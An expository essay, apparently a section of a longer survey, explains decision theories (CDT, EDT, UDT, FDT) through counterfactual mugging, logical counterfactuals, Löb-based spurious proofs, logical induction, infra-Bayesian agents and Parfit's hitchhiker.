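An agent who updates on tails assigns probability zero to heads. She then sees only a choice between losing $100 and keeping it, so she refuses to pay, even though she would have agreed to the deal before the toss. LessWrong calls this dynamic inconsistency and adds that CDT and EDT agents change their minds at different moments.

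| When the agent must decide | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes its model of her | pay | pay | pay |
| After that, before she learns how the coin landed | refuse | pay | pay |
| After she sees tails | refuse | refuse | pay |

A CDT agent can influence the model only before it exists. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the model until she sees tails. After that, the model no longer matters to her.

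The table assumes that the agent is sure she isn't the copy inside Omega's simulation. If she thinks she might be, she may pay even under CDT, because paying in the simulation causes the real agent to receive the $10,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies this possibility by pairing CDT with different theories of "self-locating belief", which are rules for how confident an agent should be about where in a problem she is. Those beliefs can't depend on her utilities, so she can't choose them just to justify paying.

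### Is it right to pay after tails?

Nesov rules out easy ways around the problem by stipulating that you had no chance to sign a contract beforehand and will never meet Omega again. He also makes the coin deterministic, so that if quantum mechanics produces parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them. Almost nobody in any world then receives the $10,000, which poses a problem for AlephNeil, who defends UDT partly on the grounds that every outcome of a random event really occurs somewhere.

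One commenter on the post gives an argument for paying that doesn't rely on parallel worlds. If the coin had landed heads and Omega had told you that you missed out on $10,000 because you would have refused to pay on tails, you would wish you were a payer. Heads and tails are equally likely, so you should want to be a payer, and being a payer means paying when Omega asks. A causal decision theorist will agree that you should want to be a payer, but not that you should therefore pay when asked.

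Refusing looks worse in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays gains $9,900 whichever way it lands, while someone who refuses gets nothing. A CDT agent still refuses, because by the time Omega asks, her payment can't affect what she receives. This is a good argument for caring about what you would have done in the other case. But paying is harder to justify in Nesov's original version, because the person who pays gets nothing back.

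Transparent Newcomb is an intermediate case. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that agents who update can expect about $11,000 from it, while an agent bound to take one box on seeing the million can expect $990,010. The bound agent gives up $1,000 when she sees the million, but she usually gets the million.

### Two copies, two letters

In 2010 Dai found a bug in his algorithm, which the following problem illustrates. Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

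Suppose the copy with number 1 considers returning A. She needs to know what this implies about what the copy with number 2 returns. If it implies that the other copy also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, and she expects nothing either way. If it implies that the other copy returns B, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns A, so both options look worth $10 and she might as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

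The revised theory, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. It sets the input aside and compares the four possible mappings from numbers to letters. Two of them earn $10 for each copy, and the algorithm breaks the tie by a fixed rule, say by taking the one that sends 1 to A and 2 to B. Only then does each copy look up her own number. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a policy f in place of an input and an output, and the agent maximises

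EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

She can do this calculation once, before any input arrives, and afterwards she just consults the answer.

An agent running the original version, UDT 1, could also succeed here if her mathematical intuition happened to make her confident that input 2 yields B and input 1 yields A, but nothing in UDT 1 gives her a reason to have that intuition. An example from LessWrong shows the effect of a worse intuition. Someone shows the agent a coin toss and offers her $10 or $20, but she gets nothing unless she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Suppose she treats her two responses as independent and thinks it more than 2/3 likely that she would have asked for $10 in the other case. Under UDT 1 she then asks for $10, while under UDT 1.1 she always picks the policy of asking for $20.

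This remedy requires choosing among kⁿ policies when there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, so twenty inputs with yes-or-no outputs already give more than a million policies. It also relies on both copies breaking ties in the same way, which is safe to assume only if they share their source code and preferences.

### How published FDT differs

The formula Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017 sets the output for one observation at a time, as UDT 1 does, so it can have the same bug. They say the choice between this formula and the policy version they prefer matters in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in the ones their paper discusses.

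Both versions are updateless. MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing a policy isn't enough, because an agent who first conditions on tails and then compares policies still finds that policies that pay on tails leave her $100 worse off.

UDT and FDT also differ in how they handle the impossible supposition. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Soares says that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of graphs and hopes instead for something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on her output using probabilities that reflect her uncertainty about logic. MacDermott and colleagues still class UDT with the functional theories, because the dependence it is meant to capture seems to be the same as FDT's. Neither theory has a complete formal definition, so it's hard to compare them more precisely.

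### Whose prior, and from when?

An agent following UDT uses her prior, but people acquire beliefs gradually, and the formula doesn't specify which point in time the prior should come from. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated the problem with No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

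Before either of them turns up, there may be no reason to think one more likely than the other, so an agent who uses that early prior sets p at ½ and refuses. Once Omega has appeared, p is close to zero, and an agent who uses a prior from that moment pays. But if she may take Omega's arrival into account, it is unclear why she may not also take the coin into account. Another commenter framed this as a dilemma, in which the old prior seems obviously out of date and paying just loses money under the current one. A supporter of UDT can insist on the earliest prior and accept that she will sometimes refuse as a result. That is consistent, but it makes her choices depend on whatever she happened to believe before she knew much.

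### A mugging that turns on a digit of pi

Suppose that Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, it asks for $100, and if the digit is 1, it gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on 0. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives each value probability ½, and by that prior she should pay. Then she calculates the digit and gets 0. If she is updateless about mathematics as well as about coins, she still pays, for the sake of a world she can now prove impossible. If Omega comes back every week with the same digit, she pays $100 a week forever.

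Her prior must include some mathematics, because she needs it to work out that Omega's prediction depends on her output. Including enough to reason about Omega while leaving out the digit is difficult. *Doubts about Updatelessness* tries the idea with a universal inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without being given theorems. The inductor gives some positive probability to the whole sequence of π's digits, so after conditioning on enough of the early digits it becomes confident of the distant ones. In that version of the mugging, Omega either gives the agent $2 or takes $1. An agent with this prior is willing to pay if the digit is the one that earns her $2, in which case Omega never asks, and refuses if it is the other.

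*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* splits the agent into one process that produces logical facts and another that chooses a policy. The construction fails because it makes the agent updateless about which logical theory is true, when the agent needs to be updateless about the results of computations. Hiding theorems from the agent doesn't help if its prior, in effect, already contains those results.

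One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent who does this pays when Omega uses a coin and refuses when it uses π, and she never has a reason to avoid thinking. She gives up what she would have expected to gain from the π mugging before doing the calculation, which seems a tolerable loss if such muggings are rare. But the two kinds of learning can overlap, since someone who reads a digit of π off a calculator screen learns a mathematical fact by observation.

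### Does being updateless mean refusing to learn?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the digit of π is one instance of a trade-off that applies to every piece of information. Knowing the digit might help the agent in many situations she can't foresee. But if she lets it affect what she does, she can no longer coordinate with the version of herself who would have faced the other digit.

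She might try to sort facts into those she should use and those she should ignore. Soto replies that the same problem arises in choosing how to sort them. If her sorting procedure depends on the facts, she has already let them influence her. If it doesn't, she is relying on her prior to sort them, which is what being updateless means.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because she responds to new information as her past self would have wanted. Ignorance would benefit her only if someone punished her for knowing things and harmed himself by doing so.

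Yudkowsky is right about a single agent judged by her own prior. She can always choose a policy that ignores what she learns, so having the information can't lower the value of her best policy unless somebody else reacts to her having it. Soto agreed, and said that his talk of agents being afraid of information was partly a caricature. He worries that the agent must decide in advance which facts her acts will depend on, and that her prior may be bad.

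The game of chicken shows how this could go wrong. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. A driver who learns that the other is committed to going straight does best to swerve, so each has a motive to commit first and ignore whatever she learns later. Suppose both have priors on which most opponents swerve for a committed driver. Going straight whatever she learns can then be the best policy for each driver given her prior, and if both follow it, they crash. Each would have done better with a more accurate prior, but she chose her policy before she could improve her prior.

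Soto disputes that superintelligent AI systems would avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. He says Yudkowsky expects agents that capable to find a way to coordinate, but Soto knows of no convincing argument that their priors would be similar enough. Updatelessness can't settle this, because it specifies how agents should use a prior, not which prior they should have.

### What Dai thinks is still unsolved

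Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) suggests that MIRI made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thinks this line of work mainly shows that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised. He is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and lists seven problems that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved.

The list of problems also includes races to commit, as in chicken, and the lack of a workable way to be updateless about logic. Another problem is indexical values, which refer to oneself, such as wanting *me* to be comfortable rather than my copy. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of programs and has no term for "me", so the theory avoids the conflicts that selfishness creates between copies only by assuming that the agent isn't selfish, though people apparently are, at least in part. UDT also treats disputes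 about how to reason from one's own existence as differences in preference rather than belief, and Dai asks whether that is correct and where such preferences would come from.

UDT also makes game theory more confusing. Suppose a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents is paired at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which kind of agent their partner is. The UDT agents cooperate, since most of their partners will do whatever they do. The CDT agents defect. With the payoffs from the twin dilemma, a CDT agent can expect exactly $1,000 more than a UDT agent, whatever the mix. The UDT agents are still far better off than if they all defected, but anyone who recommends UDT because its followers end up richer has to explain why the CDT agents in this population end up richer still.

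The remaining problems concern the mathematical intuition. Dai's agent can read her own source code and treat her resemblance to other agents as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans can't do this, and it is unclear how they should estimate the resemblance instead. Even for an agent who can read her source code, nobody has settled whether "if S returned Y" should be a conditional or a counterfactual, how to define either one, or whether the definitions would lead to sensible decisions.

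## Can a logically impossible "what if" be given a precise meaning?

Philosophers usually explain counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if it had rained, the streets would have been wet" is true when the streets are wet in the rainy worlds most like ours. If the "if" part is impossible, it holds in no possible world, so no world can make the counterfactual false. The counterfactual then counts as trivially true, whatever its "then" part is.

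The standard account doesn't help an FDT agent choose. Suppose her decision function in fact returns "one box". It is then true that if it had returned "both boxes", she would have got $1,000, and also true that she would have got $1 billion. She can't rank her options if every claim about what would have happened had she chosen differently is true.

Formal logic has the same feature, known as the principle of explosion: anything follows from a contradiction. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with how people think about P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and this would still seem sensible after someone proved that they differ. Pure logic would then give us no more reason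 to say that the encryption would fail than that it would be fine.

### Does the agent need the impossible supposition?

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks that most agents don't need logically impossible "what ifs". He is a causal decision theorist, but he grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument and asks what they require. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" is ambiguous, like "the number of planets". The number of planets could have been seven, but the number eight couldn't have been seven. Similarly, "whatever algorithm I use returns 'both boxes'" describes something possible, because I might have used another algorithm. But "this particular function returns 'both boxes'" is impossible if the function in fact returns "one box".

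Kocurek argues that FDT gives its usual advice on the first reading. If the agent had used an algorithm that takes both boxes, the predictor would have examined that algorithm and left the opaque box empty. In the earlier proposal FDT′, by contrast, the agent compares other functions while the predictor has still modelled her actual one. The twin prisoner's dilemma looks harder for the first reading, because if my algorithm had been different, my twin's might have stayed the same, unless I also suppose a change in whatever made us alike.

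The two readings are equivalent only if the agent is certain that she would still be using the same function whatever it returned. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. Few people know which function describes their decision-making, so few could be certain of this, although he allows for exceptions. The assumption is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which are the agents FDT's inventors had in mind, but even these agents need counterpossibles.

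Philosophers have several ways of making counterpossibles non-trivial. One is to add impossible worlds, where contradictions can be true, and look for the ones most like ours. Another is to extend causal models with nodes for facts that couldn't have been otherwise, which is close to what FDT's graph does. A third uses only possible worlds but changes what the words mean. For example, someone who says "if tomatoes were vegetables, this would be a vegetable soup" is trying out another way of using "vegetable", rather than imagining a strange tomato.

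Schwarz raised the worry that an agent who supposes that A and not-A are both true seems to give each of them probability 1, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation have to sum to 1. Kocurek answers that the agent may use a non-classical "not" inside her supposition, while the theorist describing her uses the ordinary one. The axioms of probability, he says, only have to hold in the theorist's language.

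That reply makes the expected utilities well defined, but it doesn't determine what they should be. Kocurek suggests that an agent can test a counterpossible by exploring reinterpretations that make its antecedent true. But there are a vast number of these, and which ones are reasonable depends on context. He concedes that in this sense the problem remains.

### Who draws the graph?

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to turn counterpossible reasoning into a procedure. One takes a "logical graph" with a node for each algorithm and performs the same kind of surgery on it that FDT's formula uses.

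Someone has to build the graph first, and a description of the world in terms of transistors has no node labelled "my algorithm". Whoever adds one has to recognise the same algorithm in another machine, even when a programmer has written it in another language or deliberately obscured it. Recognising exact copies isn't enough. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who makes the same move as her 80% of the time. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If the graph has an arrow from her algorithm to the opponent's move, along with a source of randomness, cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the graph omits the arrow because the opponent isn't a copy, defecting looks better by 1, whatever the opponent does.

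It is also unclear how a change should spread from one algorithm to another. A program that calls the agent's algorithm would be affected, but it is harder to say whether the change should reach a program that correlates with hers without referring to it, or a person working from a rough impression of her. Statisticians can sometimes infer which variables cause which from patterns of correlation, and one could try the same with mathematical facts. But those patterns exist only among facts the agent is still unsure of, so she would have to forget some of what she knows before she could look for them.

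### Letting proofs find the copies

The other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. If the whole environment is a program, a proof about what it computes will include the effects of the agent's output through every copy of her, however well hidden. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits a precise version to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent is a program A, and the universe is a program U that returns a utility. A uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, to search for proofs of sentences like "if A returns a, then U returns u", and then takes the action with the best proven result.

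In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and tries every action for each one. It returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it finds no proof that either move yields a payoff of 3, so it moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields that, and cooperates. The search relies on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program.

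Good predictions can hurt a UDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player is paid her own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that UDT agents are superb predictors writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

### A valid proof that taking $10 is worthless

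A worse problem comes from how logic defines "if". The sentence "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So when an agent doesn't take an action, every sentence that begins "if the agent takes that action" is true.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an agent, A, choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. U returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. A spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5; otherwise it returns 10. This looks safe, because $5 isn't better than $10.

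The argument uses Löb's theorem. Write □P for "P is provable". If arithmetic proves that □P implies P, then it proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. With enough time, A finds a proof of the kind it is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so it returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
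4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Arithmetic is strong enough to prove line 5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and its conclusion is true. A rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and this conclusion is true only because A rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought won't help A, because the proof contains no mistake.

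Line 2 depends on a fact about the agent as well as a fact about arithmetic. As Benson-Tilsen points out, an agent can infer "I will find it and act on it" from "a proof exists" only if it knows a good deal about the order of its own search. If it could make this inference without that knowledge, it could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant's program avoids this problem because its code treats the two notes differently, taking the $10 by default.

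They admit this is slightly a cheat. A fairer program that looks for short proofs first will take the $10, since U is so simple that the legitimate proofs are short. But if determining U's output requires a long computation, the legitimate proofs get longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, because it doesn't require working out what happens after A returns 10.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) presents a version in which a second program supplies the proof. The agent checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can provide a valid proof that the $5 is best, and the agent's acceptance makes the proof's conclusion true. So it isn't enough for the "mathematical intuition" in Dai's UDT to produce only valid arguments.

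### Playing chicken with arithmetic

Vladimir Nesov's patch, known as playing chicken with the universe, adds a step before the agent's usual search. If the agent can prove that it *won't* take some action, it takes that action immediately. If arithmetic proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the action would make the conclusion false. It therefore can't first prove that it won't take the $10 and then deduce nonsense about what would happen if it did. Benson-Tilsen finds the patch unsatisfying, partly because the agent undermines its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

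Searching for the best outcomes first has the same effect without the extra rule. In the choice between the notes, the agent first tries to prove "if A returns 5, then U returns 10". It can't find a proof, because if it did, it would return 5, U would return 5, and a false sentence would be provable in arithmetic. It next tries "if A returns 10, then U returns 10", which follows directly from U's code, and it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, starting with the best possible outcome for every action is the only order that guarantees the best available result.

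This works because the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a program that always returns Low, when Med would pay more and High would pay most. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never returns Med, so one can also prove that if it returned Med, it would get the top payoff. The procedure can then recommend Med. If logical implication captured what would happen, the procedure wouldn't credit Med with High's payoff. It may make no sense to ask what such a program should choose, and in their longer paper Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, but the payoff credited to Med would still be wrong.

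Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that proofs could still pick out the real consequences. Roughly, B would be a consequence of A when "if A, then B" has a proof and "if A, then not B" has none, or only a much longer one. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as practically everyone believes, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

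Arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, even though intuitively action 1 would pay 10. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Then arithmetic is consistent, and the agent's search must have succeeded. Arithmetic can prove that the search succeeded, so it can also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the supposition is contradictory. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

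The proof reasons backwards, from the act to the successful search that would have caused it. An intervention on a causal graph blocks this kind of inference by cutting the arrows that lead into the act. Nobody has found a good equivalent for logic, so proof search still has the same problem as the graph approach.

*Troll Bridge* contains a similar case. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge, for a loss of 10, if the agent crosses only because arithmetic is inconsistent. If the agent has proved that crossing leads to the loss and crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing leads to something better. Arithmetic is then inconsistent, and the troll does blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove, without any assumption, that crossing leads to the loss, so it stays put even though the bridge is safe. *My Current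 Take on Counterfactuals* mentions two ways to avoid this result. The agent can let its expectations depend less strictly on what it has proved, or it can use a separate notion of counterfactual, as CDT does. The second option still requires an account of where the agent gets that notion.

### Betting on your own output

Ordinary conditional probability can handle a logically impossible condition only while the reasoner is unsure that it is impossible. A mathematician can ask how likely some result would be if an unproved conjecture were false. Once she accepts a proof of the conjecture, that condition has probability zero and the conditional probability is undefined. An agent who knows what she will choose has the same problem with every other option. Demski and Garrabrant add that standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so a Bayesian agent who knows her own source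 code already knows her choice.

*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade on the sentences, and it sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Conditioning such a "logical inductor" on a sentence consistent with its axioms produces another logical inductor.

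But once the axioms include the agent's source code, an output she never gives is inconsistent with them. If the price of the condition falls to zero, the definition sets every probability conditional on it to 1, by the principle of explosion. The agent is then no better off than with the standard possible-worlds account.

Positive prices don't guarantee sensible answers either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* returns to the $5 and $10 notes with an agent that compares the market's conditional expectations. A trader that begins with most of the money can bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet lowers the market's expectation for taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. Because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet the next day.

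This shows only that some logical inductors go wrong. One commenter observes that the example no longer works if the prices must respect elementary logic and everything proved so far, because its payoffs are easy to prove. But the example was meant to represent harder cases, in which the agent can't prove what her actions lead to and has to learn from experience.

She can get that experience by exploring, which means taking every action with some small probability, often written ε. She will then eventually take the $10, which settles the bets about it, and the malicious trader loses money. Being *unsure* what she will do isn't enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent who always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. This agent expects going right to end badly, because she would have to be insane to do it. Actually going right some of the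 time would correct that expectation.

Exploration is risky when some actions are disastrous. The agent also learns what happens when she does something *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when she does it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might not foresee a random theft, which could be profitable, but a policy of stealing would keep her from being hired.

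The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem from *Two Major Obstacles*. The agent gains a little by taking the $10 rather than the $5, but gains much more if a predictor expects her to take the $5. The predictor has exactly the same beliefs as she does, so neither knows when she will explore. Exploring therefore doesn't change the prediction, and the $10 looks better. She settles on taking the $10 nearly every time and misses the large reward. She learns CDT's answer because random exploration works like an intervention on her act alone.

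A newer approach uses self-prediction instead of intervention. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that learns about its environment from outside. The adapted agents predict their own actions together with what they will perceive, so their beliefs about themselves and about the world affect each other. An agent can then use its own likely behaviour to predict similar agents. It ends up reasoning as EDT recommends, and cooperates with a twin without using any counterpossibles. But it still relies on conditioning, as EDT does, so it must give some probability to the actions it will reject.

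### Planning for the worst environment

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in 2020, changes the form of the agent's hypotheses. A hypothesis can say how the environment responds to the agent's whole policy, so the predictor's behaviour is part of the description from the start. The theory is also meant for agents who can't put a probability on everything. An infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of hypotheses without weighting them, and she judges a policy π by the worst of them:

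value of π = the smallest expected return of π under any hypothesis she admits

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian. She then chooses the policy with the highest value. When she observes something, she also records the value at stake in the branches that the observation ruled out, which helps keep her later evaluations consistent with her earlier ones.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind for simple one-step problems. In their Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking only the opaque box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always taking one box earns 10α dollars on average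 and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose the better policy both above and below 0.55.

Aryal and colleagues conclude that the agent chooses correctly and for the correct reason. However, they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say it had nothing to learn. The formula for the prediction already contains p, so whoever wrote it had already specified what depends on the agent's policy. The worst-case rule plays no part because there is only one environment. The experiment shows that the framework can express this dependence, but not that an agent can discover it.

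The worst-case rule matters in their other experiments, which have no predictor. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines that each pay $1 with a probability that may change at every step. The probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least $0.40 per play. A Bayesian agent needs a prior to choose. A uniform prior also favours the second machine, but some priors favour the first.

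In the last experiment, one machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learns the reward rates in the usual way, but it does not assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret measures how much an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

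| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, but far better than one with a terrible prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. So far the method handles only single-step problems with finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

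### Are logical counterfactuals the wrong tool?

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) argues that nobody should reason about impossible worlds. An agent who knows everything about herself and her situation has only one consistent future, so there is nothing to decide. To create a decision problem, she should erase some of what she knows until the rest is consistent with several possibilities, and then compare those.

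When choosing between the $5 and $10 notes, the agent forgets that she maximises utility and knows only that she follows some strategy that takes the $5 with probability p and the $10 otherwise. All these strategies are possible, and the one with p = 0 is the best. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, she forgets that she has seen the million and compares agents who take one box and find the million in it with agents who take both boxes and find no million. On this view, playing chicken is a trick that lets an agent behave as if she had forgotten something she still knows.

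This explains rather well why the puzzles look easy to outsiders. When we read about the two notes, we don't know what the agent will do, so we can consistently imagine either choice. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that describing a decision problem with a gap where the agent goes already separates her from the rest of the world, and making that separation is most of the problem. They consider that there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, but they don't think this would remove the puzzle. People reliably take the $10. Even someone who thinks "I'd have to be blind to take the $5" still expects the $5 to be worse, and theorists would like to know what she is doing that the formal agents aren't.

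Erasing information also requires judgement. Suppose that after the transparent Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get to choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while two-boxers get to choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent who forgets everything about how she decides can't tell what either group would end up with. Chris_Leong's solution is to compare whole policies covering all three choices, as UDT does. The general method is to replace the agent's function f with another function f′ that gives the output she is considering and resembles f in the right ways, which Chris_Leong doesn't specify. Kocurek similarly lacks a rule for which reinterpretations are reasonable, and Aryal and colleagues filled the same gap by writing the predictor's formula themselves.

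## Should you pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once you are safe?

A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a lift to the city for $1,000. She has no cash, so she would have to use a cash machine when they arrive, and the driver can't make her do it. But he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying when she promises to pay. She values her life at $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit and ask whether she should pay if she reaches the city. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), Yudkowsky makes both characters perfectly selfish so that gratitude and guilt don't affect the answer.

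A CDT agent doesn't pay. She is already in the city, and handing over $1,000 can't cause the driver to have rescued her. An EDT agent doesn't pay either. She can see that she is in the city, so paying would give her no further good news about the rescue, only the bad news that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can work this out while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. (An agent who wrongly believed that she would pay could promise sincerely, get her lift and then change her mind.)

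An FDT agent in the city considers what her decision function returns for the input "I am in the city and I owe $1,000". The driver's judgement of her also depends on that output. If it were "refuse", the driver would probably have left her to die, so she pays. A UDT agent compares the policies of paying and refusing using her prior from before the driver judged her, and also pays.

Defenders of EDT ask causal theorists why they aren't rich. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT agents face the same question in cases like this one, where an agent would benefit from binding herself in advance. By their classification, an updateless EDT agent would pay too, but an FDT agent who first conditioned on being in the city would not. So the hitchhiker case is mainly about whether an agent should update on what she sees, and less about logical counterfactuals.

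### How good does the driver have to be?

Let V be the value of being rescued, c the price and p the driver's accuracy, and count being left in the desert as zero. The driver rescues a traveller who would pay with probability p, and one who would refuse with probability 1 − p. The two policies are worth:

- pay: p(V − c)
- refuse: (1 − p)V

Paying is the better policy when (2p − 1)V > pc. With the numbers above, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000, a difference of $979,010. The policies are equally good when p = V/(2V − c), or about 50.03%, so the driver's predictions only have to be slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy.

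If the driver's predictions are 99% accurate, paying remains the better policy for any price up to about $989,900. A driver who knew this could charge an FDT agent nearly everything her life is worth to her. A CDT agent can't reliably get a lift even for a dollar, because she wouldn't pay once she was safe and the driver would probably predict that.

These averages describe the traveller's prospects before the driver decides. Once she is in the city, refusing to pay leaves her $1,000 better off. Both sides accept both calculations but disagree about which one should determine whether she pays.

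### The same problem with two transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into two boxes, one of which always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicts that she will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. Finding the million corresponds to being rescued, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver.

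Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, and let q be the probability that the agent takes both boxes if the large one is *empty*. Her two possible responses to full boxes are then worth:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares's paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) An agent who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the other $1,000, so q should be 1. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as in Parfit's hitchhiker, because a traveller left in the desert also keeps her $1,000.

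Topper uses one simulated environment to represent both problems and notes that an FDT agent expects $10 more here than in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. This is because, if the predictor makes a mistake, the agent sees the empty box and takes the $1,000.

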